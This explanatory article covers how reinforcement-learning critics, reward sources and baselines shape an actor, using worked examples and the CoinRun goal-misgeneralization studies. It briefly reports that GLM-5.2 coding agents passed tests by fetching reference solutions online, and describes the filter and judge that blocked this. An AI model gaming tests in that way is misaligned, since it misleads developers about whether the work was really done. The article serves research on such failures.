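# Where the evaluation standard resides after a training-time critic is removed

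## Actors, critics and reward sources, and which of them is deployed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and is adjusted by a training algorithm so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it for game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots. Many methods train two neural networks together: an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which predicts how much reward the actor will collect. Developers usually release only the actor, without the critic or the source of the reward. The released system therefore lacks the parts that ranked outcomes as better or worse during training. That ranking is the evaluation standard. The actor may have taken it over or lost it, or the standard may only ever have shaped the actor from outside.

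GLM-5.2, a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a current example. Anyone can use it as a chatbot or download its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Earlier GLM models were trained with a method that compares several attempts at the same task. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team switched for GLM-5.2 to proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a critic scores each attempt separately. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic-based method that Z.ai used in that training. The download list on Z.ai's release page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, offers GLM-5.2 only as one model at two numerical precisions, with no critic or grader. A critic helped correct the model token by token during training, but the model now answers users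 without it.

### The basic terms

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, a decision-maker observes a state and picks an action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The actor, also called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible action in a given state. Running a chatbot means drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process.

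The reward can be very sparse. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train language models on reasoning problems with a checking program that gives +1 or −1 on the last token of an answer and zero on every earlier token.

The value of a state is the average total reward that the current actor would collect from there if it carried on many times. With rewards of +1 and −1, a success rate of *p* gives a value of 2*p* − 1. Suppose an actor solves a certain problem in three attempts out of ten. The value at the prompt is then −0.4. Suppose it now writes a good opening line, and from that line it succeeds eight times out of ten, so that the value has risen to 0.6. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the actor's average from the same point:

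A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the actor takes action *a* and then continues as usual. If we treat the opening line as a single action, its advantage is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. An arithmetic error that cuts the chance of success from 80% to 10% has an advantage of −1.4.

The checking program supplies none of these intermediate figures. It marks only the finished answer, so the critic has to estimate how the prospects rose and fell along the way. On one mathematics problem that Shen and colleagues plot, the critic's forecast rises when the response identifies the candidate values and again when it settles on the requested term, 4/5. A failure produces little correction if the critic had forecast it, and a lot if it was surprising. Among long failed answers, which all had a reward of −1, Shen and colleagues found that the average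 advantage was close to zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones.

### Why the critic does not set the standard

Most confusion about what a trained system has "internalized" comes from treating the critic and the reward source, which issues the reward, as the same thing. Reward sources come in several kinds. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatic verifiers, such as unit tests for code, from reward models, networks that learn from human preference judgements to score complete answers. A language model can also do the grading. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that operates a computer's command line, and its reward source runs each task's own tests and gives a higher reward when more of them pass. In each case the source determines which outcomes count as better.

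The critic learns to predict the reward that the source will issue to one particular actor. Besta and colleagues distinguish the critic from a reward model by whether it changes during training. The reward model stays frozen to keep the target fixed, while PPO retrains the critic after every batch of answers because the actor has changed. The correct value of the same half-written proof could rise from −0.8 early in training to +0.9 late in training, with an identical checker, because the later actor can finish it.

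A critic can predict reward perfectly even when the standard behind that reward is bad. Coding agents sometimes pass their tests by fetching the reference solution from the internet, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 took such shortcuts more often than its predecessor. A critic trained on those passes would correctly predict a high reward when the agent opened the solution, so making the critic more accurate would not have helped. Z.ai's team added a filter to flag suspect tool calls, had a separate language model judge the flagged ones, and blocked the shortcuts by returning dummy data.

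A sound reward source can also be paired with a poor critic. Hou and colleagues found that inaccurate forecasts from the critic make the advantages noisy and can ruin the actor's updates. To keep the critic current, they update it twice for each update of the actor. The checker's standard for a correct answer stays the same throughout, but a poor critic hinders the actor's progress towards meeting it.

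"Critic" and "reward source" are roles, and the same network can move from one to the other. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes it, calibrates its forecasts and continues training with those forecasts as the only reward. In one setting, with answers capped at 5,120 tokens, this matched PPO with a verifier. Once frozen, the network no longer learns to predict rewards from another source, and its outputs become the standard, including any errors.

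In a textbook passage quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, Sutton and Barto reserve "critic" for a value function used in bootstrapping, which means using its forecast in place of reward not yet observed. Papers on language models generally use the word somewhat more broadly, for any value network trained alongside the actor.

### One training step

The design goes back to *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983), which used it to balance a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. An "adaptive critic element" turned that rare signal into a moment-to-moment evaluation for the element that steered the cart.

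An actor-critic step today follows the same pattern. In Liu's *Actor-Critic Methods*, the current actor first produces some behaviour. The algorithm then fits the critic to the rewards that followed, computes advantages from the critic's forecasts, and shifts the actor towards actions with positive advantage. The cycle repeats with new behaviour.

PPO on a language model fills in the details as follows.

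1. The actor writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token it chose.
2. The reward source marks each finished answer. A reference model, usually a frozen copy of the actor from before reinforcement learning, supplies its own probabilities for the same tokens. In the version that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, set out, each token carries a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the last token also carries the mark.
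3. The critic reads the answer and puts out a forecast at every token.
4. The software computes advantages. The simplest estimate is r + γV(s′) − V(s): the reward at this token, plus the forecast after it, minus the forecast before it. The discount γ is often 1 for language models. In practice PPO blends such differences over many later tokens.
5. The actor's weights change so that tokens with positive advantage become more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so. PPO limits the size of the change. If ρ is the new probability of a token divided by its old one, the quantity to maximize is the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. Once a good token's probability has grown by the fraction ε, pushing it further earns nothing.
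6. The critic's weights change to reduce the squared gap between its forecasts and the reward that arrived.

The last two steps can go in either order. Yang and colleagues update the critic first, but compute the advantages from the forecasts it made before that update.

The actor and critic often start out nearly identical. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts the critic from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as the actor, then gives the critic 50 training steps in forecasting before the actor begins to learn. This method was also used in training GLM-5.2. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a similar setup with 20 training steps for the critic. So the critic is typically a second language model that outputs a number instead of token probabilities.

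When the actor and critic are separate networks, the actor receives only the advantages from the critic. Shen and colleagues' update treats these as constants, so no adjustment flows from the critic's weights into the actor's. Networks that share layers allow more to pass. Shen and colleagues' critic also estimates how hard each prompt is before the actor attempts it, and the software favours prompts with an estimated success rate near one half, so the critic affects what the actor practises as well as how it is corrected.

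The critic only scores text that the actor has already produced. Removing it after the last update ends its correction of the actor but leaves the actor's output probabilities unchanged. Whatever the actor has learned of the standard is by then in its own weights.

### What developers keep

| Component | Job during PPO | Changes during PPO? | In the usual release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Chooses tokens | Yes | Yes |
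| Critic | Forecasts the current actor's reward | Yes | No |
| Reward source | Marks answers | Normally no | No |
| Reference model | Limits the actor's drift | No | No |
| Sampled answers and advantages | Material for one round of updates | Replaced each round | No |

Liu and colleagues observed in 2023 that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy, and that trainers either do not save the critic or do not release it. Memory use is one likely reason. According to Hou and colleagues, a critic roughly doubles the memory needed during training, and a user who only wants answers would gain nothing from loading it. GLM-5.2's download list does not include a critic either, but this does not show that Z.ai deleted it, since a company can keep a critic for the next round of training.

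Something like the reward source is sometimes present in deployment, though the table suggests it is absent. A programmer who uses a coding model can run a test suite on its output, and the model may read the results and try again. Those tests are part of the programmer's project and rank the model's work from outside, much as the training tests did, so their presence is not evidence of what the actor contains.

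### Three meanings of "internalized"

People who say a model has internalized its training standard may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

*Conformity* means the deployed actor behaves as the standard requires. *Recoverability* means an outside observer can reconstruct the standard from the actor's weights, its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) or its behaviour. *Evaluation in use* means the actor itself computes an evaluation and its choices depend on the result.

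Suppose a chess programmer solves the endgame of king and rook against king by scoring every position according to how quickly it leads to checkmate, then saves the best move for each position and deletes the scores. A program that looks up moves in this table conforms perfectly to the scoring standard but evaluates nothing, since it retrieves each move without comparing it with any other. An observer with the table can still recover the standard by playing out each position against the best defence and counting the moves to mate, which reproduces the deleted scores.

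Another table might cover only positions in which the quickest mate also captures the queen. A program that follows this table conforms to the standard on every position covered, but nobody can recover the standard from the table alone, because the standard could have rewarded either mates or captures.

A third program adds up the value of the pieces after each possible move and picks the move with the best total. This program does evaluate, which can be tested by raising the value of a bishop from 3 points to 9 and seeing that its moves change. The lookup table has no such number to change. But the third program evaluates material, so if the standard was winning the game, it fails that standard whenever the winning move gives up a queen.

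Each trained system in the sections that follow therefore needs a separate answer on all three counts. These answers are harder to find for neural networks than for chess programs, because a network's internal values are not labelled the way a chess program's value for a bishop is. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces the full-sized critic with a small readout that is fitted to the actor's internal states during training and estimates value. On two language models, this method scored higher overall than PPO with a separate critic. The result is good evidence that a forecast of the reward can be recovered from the actor's internal states. It does not show that the standard behind the forecast can be recovered, or that the actor's choice of tokens depends on the forecast. Testing that dependence would require altering the internal states that carry the forecast and seeing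 whether the actor then writes something else, which is the equivalent of changing the bishop's value in a chess program.

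## A two-choice example of what a critic can pass to an actor

The actor's update can use a critic's forecasts in two ways. The forecast for the state before an action can serve as a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward to make updates less noisy. The forecast for the state after an action can stand in for reward that has not yet arrived, which is called bootstrapping. An actor with a single adjustable number is enough to show why these two uses have very different effects on what the actor learns.

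The actor chooses between A, which earns a reward of 1, and B, which earns 0. It picks A with probability

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the actor's only weight. At θ = 0 the two choices are equally likely. As θ rises, p approaches 1.

### The expected update

The actor's average reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. Training can increase it by moving θ in proportion to the slope of p, which is p(1 − p) for a sigmoid. This slope is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so learning slows as the actor becomes more certain.

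The training algorithm receives one action and its reward at a time, not the average reward. Policy gradient methods estimate the slope from these samples by multiplying each reward by the score, the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with θ. Here the score is 1 − p for A and −p for B. The sampled update is 1 − p after A and zero after B, because B earns nothing. The actor chooses A with probability p, so the average update is p(1 − p), which equals the slope.

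### Subtracting a baseline

Now subtract a baseline b from every reward. The update after A becomes (1 − b)(1 − p), and the update after B becomes (0 − b)(−p), or bp. The average is

p(1 − b)(1 − p) + (1 − p)bp = p(1 − p)[(1 − b) + b] = p(1 − p)

and b has dropped out. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, derive the same average for this two-choice problem. At p = 0.5, three different baselines give these results:

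| Baseline b | Update after A | Update after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |

In the last row, where b = 3, the actor still moves towards A, the better action, at the usual average rate over many samples. Picking A makes it less likely next time, but picking the worse action makes A more likely, and this second effect is larger.

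The cancellation holds for any number of actions. The score averaged over the actor's own choices is Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0, where π(a) is the probability of action *a* and ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and a baseline only multiplies that zero. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove the result for long sequences of actions in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The baseline at each step can be any function of the current state and the earlier states and actions, and it does not have to be accurate.

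The critic's accuracy affects the noise, but a more accurate critic doesn't always reduce it. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives an exact formula for the variance that a poorly chosen baseline adds, and in this example it yields a total variance of p(1 − p)(b − (1 − p))². The variance is lowest when the baseline b is 1 − p, while a perfect critic would forecast p. The two are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, a perfect critic gives a variance of 0.0576, compared with 0.0009 with no baseline. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, argue that the average reward may also be far from the best baseline for language models, because longer answers have larger scores and length tends to correlate with reward.

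The proof does need the baseline to be independent of the action that it helps to judge. Suppose the trainer first refits the critic until its forecast at the start matches the reward that has just arrived, and only then subtracts that forecast. The baseline is now 1 after A and 0 after B, both updates are zero, and the actor learns nothing. Schulman and colleagues describe this extreme case to explain why they compute advantages with the old critic. A baseline of 2 after A and 0 after B would be worse, since the average update would be −0.25 and the actor would learn to prefer B. As *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* warns, breaking the independence condition can leave the actor with a worse final policy. (The group average in GRPO does include the answer's own reward, but Han and Hu show that this only scales the update by a fixed factor.)

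A second exception occurs in PPO-style training. A batch often comes from a slightly older copy of the actor, so the software weights each update by the ratio of new to old probability and usually limits that ratio. Suppose the older actor had p = 0.5, the current one has p = 0.6, and the software caps ratios at 1. Without the cap, the average update is 0.24 for every baseline. With the cap, it is 0.20 + 0.04b, so a baseline between 0 and 1 slightly changes the size of the update but not its direction. Only a baseline below −5 would reverse the direction, and no reasonable critic would produce one when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

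### Bootstrapping from a wrong forecast

The critic can do more if there is a step between the choice and the reward. Choosing A now leads to a state X, and choosing B leads to a state Y. The actor has nothing to decide in either state. One step later it receives a reward of 1 from X or 0 from Y, so the true values of X and Y are 1 and 0. The critic wrongly forecasts 0.2 for X and 0.6 for Y.

PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in this form. It takes the one-step estimate, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and adds up these differences from the current step onwards, with the later ones counting for less:

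advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the next forecast. At λ = 1, all the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the actual reward minus the forecast at the start.

Take γ = 1 and call the critic's forecast at the start v. The two advantages are:

- for A: (0.2 − v) + λ(1 − 0.2) = 0.2 + 0.8λ − v
- for B: (0.6 − v) + λ(0 − 0.6) = 0.6 − 0.6λ − v

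The gap between them is 1.4λ − 0.4, and the expected update is p(1 − p) times this gap. Both are zero at λ = 2/7, or about 0.29. Below that value, the actor learns to prefer B, although the reward source still gives 1 for A and 0 for B. At p = 0.5, the expected update is −0.1 when λ = 0, 0.075 when λ = 0.5, and the correct 0.25 when λ = 1.

The starting forecast v has disappeared from the gap, because it is a baseline. The forecasts for X and Y remain, because which of them enters the sum depends on the action. The same gap can be written as

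λ × (true difference) + (1 − λ) × (critic's difference) = λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × (−0.4)

so the ranking that training applies is a blend of the reward source's ranking and the critic's. Not every error does damage. A critic that forecast 5 for X and 4 for Y would be far off on both and would still produce the correct update, since its difference is right. One that forecast 0.6 and 0.4 would slow learning down without reversing it. To redirect this actor, a critic has to rank Y above X.

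Developers commonly set λ to 0.95, which gives the critic little influence when the reward comes soon after the choice. In the example, the gap at that setting is 0.93. The reward's influence shrinks with every step between the choice and the reward. If the reward arrives *n* steps after X or Y, and the critic keeps forecasting 0.2 or 0.6 until then, the gap becomes 1.4λⁿ − 0.4. At λ = 0.95 the gap turns negative once *n* reaches 25, and a language model's answer to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens.

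Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found an error of this kind in practice. They trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on competition mathematics with λ = 0.95 and, following common practice, initialized the critic from a reward model. The answers became much shorter and the scores fell. The checker scored only the final answer and was unlikely to favor any particular length, so they examined the critic. It had been trained only on finished answers, so it gave low scores to incomplete text. Its forecasts therefore rose as an answer went on, and early tokens received inflated advantages.

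Inflating the forecast equally for every possible next token would have no effect, because the inflation would cancel, as v does above. The lasting harm probably came from differences between tokens. A token that brought the answer closer to its end would lead to a higher forecast than one that opened another line of reasoning. This fits the result Yuan and colleagues got when they held the actor fixed and trained the critic on the actor's answers until the forecasts were good. The collapse in length no longer occurred. *VAPO* (2025), a later training method, adopts the same diagnosis and pretraining.

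Setting λ to 1 would remove this risk. Schulman and colleagues show that the expected update is then correct however bad the critic is, and that a lower λ adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias a more serious problem than noise, because more data will average out only the noise. Yet λ = 1 is often a poor choice, so developers accept some exposure to the critic's errors to make learning steadier. Yuan and colleagues' model, trained with a pretrained critic, scored 41.9% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination when the actor's λ was 0.99, and 29.4% when it was 1. Schulman and colleagues got their best results on a simulated two-legged robot with λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

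How much of an error survives depends on whether the critic corrects it in time. Each visit to X yields a reward of 1, where the critic had forecast 0.2. If the forecast improves while the actor still tries A fairly often, later updates undo the error's effect on θ. But as the actor learns to prefer B, it visits X less often, so the critic has fewer rewards from which to correct its forecast. If training stops while the actor prefers B, θ is negative and stays negative after the developer deletes the critic.

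### How a baseline can still change the outcome

A critic used only as a baseline cannot redirect the expected update, apart from the exceptions above. It can still affect where a particular training run ends. The proof covers only one update from a given p. That update changes p by an amount that depends on b, and the actor draws its next action from the new p.

Suppose the actor starts at p = 0.5 and picks B three times in a row, and θ moves by the full sampled update each time. With b = 0.5, each update raises θ, and p ends at 0.70. With b = −1, the reward of 0 counts as better than expected, so each B makes the next B more likely, and p ends at 0.24. The actor then has only about a one-in-four chance of trying A on its next choice. Chung and colleagues call this "committal" behaviour, in which a low baseline reinforces whatever the actor has just done. A high baseline makes the actor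 back away from its recent choices, so it keeps exploring for longer.

They measured the effect on the same two-choice problem with the natural policy gradient, a variant that here divides each sampled update by p(1 − p), so that updates no longer shrink as the actor's choice becomes nearly certain. With b = −1, they ran 100 training runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on B. They also prove that under any fixed negative baseline, this method has some chance of picking B forever. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 rules that out, because both sampled updates then favour A.

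Noise alone does not explain the difference. In a problem with three choices worth 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues show that the baseline with the least variance can leave the actor permanently on the second-best choice, while a noisier baseline set between the top two rewards always leads to the best choice. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2023) attribute the benefit of a value baseline to smaller update steps. As the actor settles on one action, its average reward approaches that action's reward and the advantage shrinks towards zero. The steps shrink too, so the actor keeps enough probability on the other actions to eventually find a better one.

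By contrast, Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges to A on the two-choice problem under any bounded baseline, and *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it converges to the best action without a baseline at any constant learning rate. Both guarantees assume unlimited training, and in Chung and colleagues' three-choice tests of the ordinary method, some runs with a low baseline had not reached the best action when training ended. Training can take very long even with a good baseline if the actor starts badly. In one simulation by Mei and colleagues, with a value baseline and the natural gradient, an actor that began with 88% of its probability on the second-best of 20 actions needed about eight million updates to move away from it.

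The effect may be small for language models under favourable conditions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group average with a constant baseline of 0, which reinforces only correct answers, or of 1, which penalizes only wrong ones. All three versions reached comparable accuracy on science questions, both with 8 training problems and with 1,024. Those runs used fresh samples for every update, and both constants lie at the edge of the safe range in the two-choice example. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks where the reward drops abruptly to zero past a threshold. A baseline made training on these tasks much steadier at a low learning rate but did not prevent failures when the learning rate was ten times higher.

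A baseline of −1 can thus help to trap an actor on B, but it contains no preference for B. It is one number applied to both actions, and if the actor had happened to start with a run of A, the same baseline would have pushed it towards A faster. The forecasts for X and Y are different, because together they rank the two actions. (The example leaves out the critic's influence on what the actor practises.)

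### Changing the reward after training

Suppose training with a sound critic stops at θ = 2.94, where p = 0.95, and the developer deletes the critic and the reward source. The actor conforms to the standard 95% of the time. An observer who reads θ can tell that training favoured A, but little else. Rewards of 10 and 9 would have produced the same expected updates as 1 and 0. A reward source that gave B the higher reward could also have produced this actor, if a bootstrapped critic had ranked the two states the wrong way round.

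Swapping the rewards, so that A earns 0 and B earns 1, tests whether the actor itself evaluates anything. The actor still picks A 95% of the time, and its average reward falls from 0.95 to 0.05. Its choices stay the same because p depends only on θ, and the reward could change θ only during training, which has stopped. If the developer resumed training with the new rewards, the expected update would be −p(1 − p), or about −0.05, and θ would start to fall. A language model might respond without further training if its prompt described the new reward, but this actor has no input that could describe the change.

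## CoinRun, where actor and critic learned different goals

The actor in the two-choice example has no inputs, so it behaves the same way in every situation. A network that takes screen images as input can be given images unlike any in its training, and its actor and critic may then respond to different features of them. Researchers found this in an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game.

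### The game and the agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin gives the only reward. A level ends when the character takes the coin, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

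In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The actor and critic shared the layers that processed the image and had separate layers on top. The network had no memory, so each action depended only on the current image.

The coin lay by the end wall in every training level. The researchers then moved it to random places that the character could reach. The actor still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

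The agent sometimes hit the coin on the way, so its score is easy to misread. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and show the agent jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained ten agents with a different algorithm and a network that had memory. These agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

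### Goal misgeneralization

The standard name for this kind of failure is now goal misgeneralization, a term in the title of Shah and colleagues' paper. A system misgeneralizes its goal when it stays competent in new conditions but its behaviour fits an objective other than the one training rewarded. An agent that got stuck or walked into enemies would instead show a failure of capability.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. The coding agents that fetched reference solutions earned high reward for behaviour their developers did not want, whereas the CoinRun actor earns low reward under a correct standard.

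The failure requires a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not later. In CoinRun the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training, because reaching the end of a level also meant reaching the coin. A weaker correlation can be enough. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless.

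Koch and colleagues say that a system has an objective, or goal, if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. They do not assume that the network represents the goal anywhere, and whether such agents really have goals is in dispute. A 2022 version of their paper makes the idea more exact by comparing two explanations of a recorded path. Either the path came from a policy that seeks some goal, or it came from a "device" that maps each observation to an action by a fixed rule. They tried the measure on artificial paths in a small grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that a path leading reliably to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeker, and about 7% for a path that wandered after the starting point changed. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

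### What the critic responded to

For the 2022 version, the researchers also examined the critic, averaging its forecasts on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In maps of which pixels most affected the forecast, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though the researchers caution that the maps don't rule out some effect from the coin.

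The critic of a similar agent had earlier shown some response to coins. In *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), its forecast jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, where coins had always appeared for this network. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the same published agent on levels with moved coins. The agent also ignored the coins, and they generally no longer raised its critic's forecast. Hilton commented that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the moved coins were not the only change. There is therefore good evidence that the critic of Koch and colleagues' agent does not respond to coins, but this may not be true of every CoinRun critic.

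### The permeable wall

So far the actor and the critic seem to have made the same mistake, since both favoured the end of the level over the coin. To tell their goals apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's forecast peaked around time step 35, when the character was just left of the wall. The actor kept moving right and passed through, as it did in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

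| Description of the actor | Coin by the end wall | Coin moved | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Stops for the coin |
| Goes to the end wall | Takes the coin | Runs on to the wall | Stays at the wall or returns |
| Moves right past hazards | Takes the coin | Runs on to the wall | Passes through |
| Observed | Takes the coin | Usually runs on to the wall | Passes through, 114 of 114 |

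Koch and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall as a proxy for the coin, and that the actor had learned to move right as a proxy for reaching the wall. They call the result a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent does not use the critic's forecast to choose its actions. The training updates that link the actor to the critic came from levels in which moving right and approaching the wall were the same thing.

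The researchers add that such a gap could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. The training arithmetic supports them. Consider a stretch of level without hazards and an actor that always moves right. The discount γ was 0.999, so a perfect critic's forecast V grows by about 0.1% with each step towards the coin. The one-step advantage from the earlier sections, r + γV(s′) − V(s), then comes to:

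- 0 for moving right
- −0.001V for standing still
- about −0.002V for moving left

The ranking is the same at every point on the stretch, whether the critic computes V from the coin, the wall or the distance covered. Even a perfect critic therefore would not correct an actor that has learned only to move right. The critic might also correctly predict value in levels with the coin in the middle, but those predictions would never enter an update if training contained no such levels.

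### Whether the wall was the critic's goal

The inconsistency between actor and critic is a solid finding. Calling the wall the critic's goal, or even its "proxy objective", is more questionable, because a critic forecasts reward. Hilton and colleagues describe the CoinRun critic's output as the time-discounted probability that the agent will complete the level. In training, a character near the end wall was about to get the coin, so a high forecast there was correct, and a critic that ignored the coin could be as accurate as one that detected it. The critic may have used the wall as evidence of coming reward.

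On the test levels this evidence was misleading. Touching the coin ends a level, so a character that reaches the wall has usually missed the coin, and this actor does not go back for it. The critic's forecast was therefore highest where little reward was left to collect. "Critic misgeneralization" is a fair name for this serious forecasting error, but the error doesn't show that the critic favoured the wall as an outcome.

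Even a critic that correctly predicted the actor's reward would not necessarily have valued the coin as the designers did. If the actor usually runs past coins in the middle of a level, an accurate critic would predict only a modest reward on seeing one there. "The true value function" could mean the expected reward for this actor or for the best possible player, and only the second would give a reachable coin its full value.

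Training levels ended at the coin, so neither network had ever received an image from beyond the wall. The critic's lower forecasts there were extrapolations, and no update had compared stopping at the wall with going through it. Koch and colleagues argue that an actor consistent with the critic should have stayed or returned. This is true of an actor that always picks the action that leads to the highest forecast, since it loses only 0.1% of the forecast per step by standing still at the wall. But PPO does not train an actor to do that, and its updates cover only the states the actor visits.

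The test therefore shows that the actor was not using the critic's forecasts to choose its actions, which is the relevant finding for a system released without its critic. It is much weaker evidence that the two networks were pursuing different goals. "Moves right" also only summarises what the actor did, and omits the skill at dodging hazards that made its behaviour look purposeful.

### Moving the coin during training

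Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the actor skipped it on test levels. adamShimi, a reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post, noted that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to cut these failures to about a third, although the agent died or got stuck more often. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and their agents then collected coins throughout test levels.

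Moved coins help because running past one now loses reward, so the updates distinguish the coin from the wall. The loss is small if moved coins are rare. If 2% of levels have one, an actor that misses them all loses at most 2% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the true goal is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training allows, a policy that pursues the proxy can pass as nearly optimal. The theorem does not show that this failure is likely, and Koch and colleagues' agents mostly did better.

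To counter misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that ignores the goal then trains increasingly on levels that expose the failure. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained with such methods misgeneralized less than agents trained on a fixed mix of levels, but the methods did not always prevent it. They also require a reward source that scores the unusual levels correctly.

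### What remains in the actor

The deployed actor meets the standard almost perfectly on the original levels, but mostly by luck when the coin is moved. An observer would also have little chance of recovering the standard from the actor's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, shows how much information that behaviour lacks. ACE used rewarded and unrewarded training images, plus unlabelled images from the new levels, to produce two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then supplied one bit of information to choose between them. An agent then trained on the chosen candidate got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

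The actor's internal states may also lack information about the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun actor hand control to an expert when the actor was uncertain. It did so mostly at the far right wall and rarely at a misplaced coin. They then trained a second network to decide when to call the expert. When this network received the raw image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. When it received only the actor's internal features, it called 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one. Trinh and colleagues infer that the features do not represent the coin. This evidence is indirect, because the second network may have failed to use weak information about the coin in those features.

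An agent can fail this way even when its network represents the intended goal. Koch and colleagues trained another agent on mazes with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that parts of a maze agent's network track the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activations in those parts with activations from mazes that had the cheese at the bottom right, the agent still mostly went to the top right, where the cheese had been in training.

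Later work also shows that observers can easily misidentify an agent's goal. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to collect yellow gems. It preferred a yellow star to a red gem, which they interpreted as a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced such choices to the colour channel of the image that an agent happened to use to detect its target. An agent's preference could vary with the random seed used in training.

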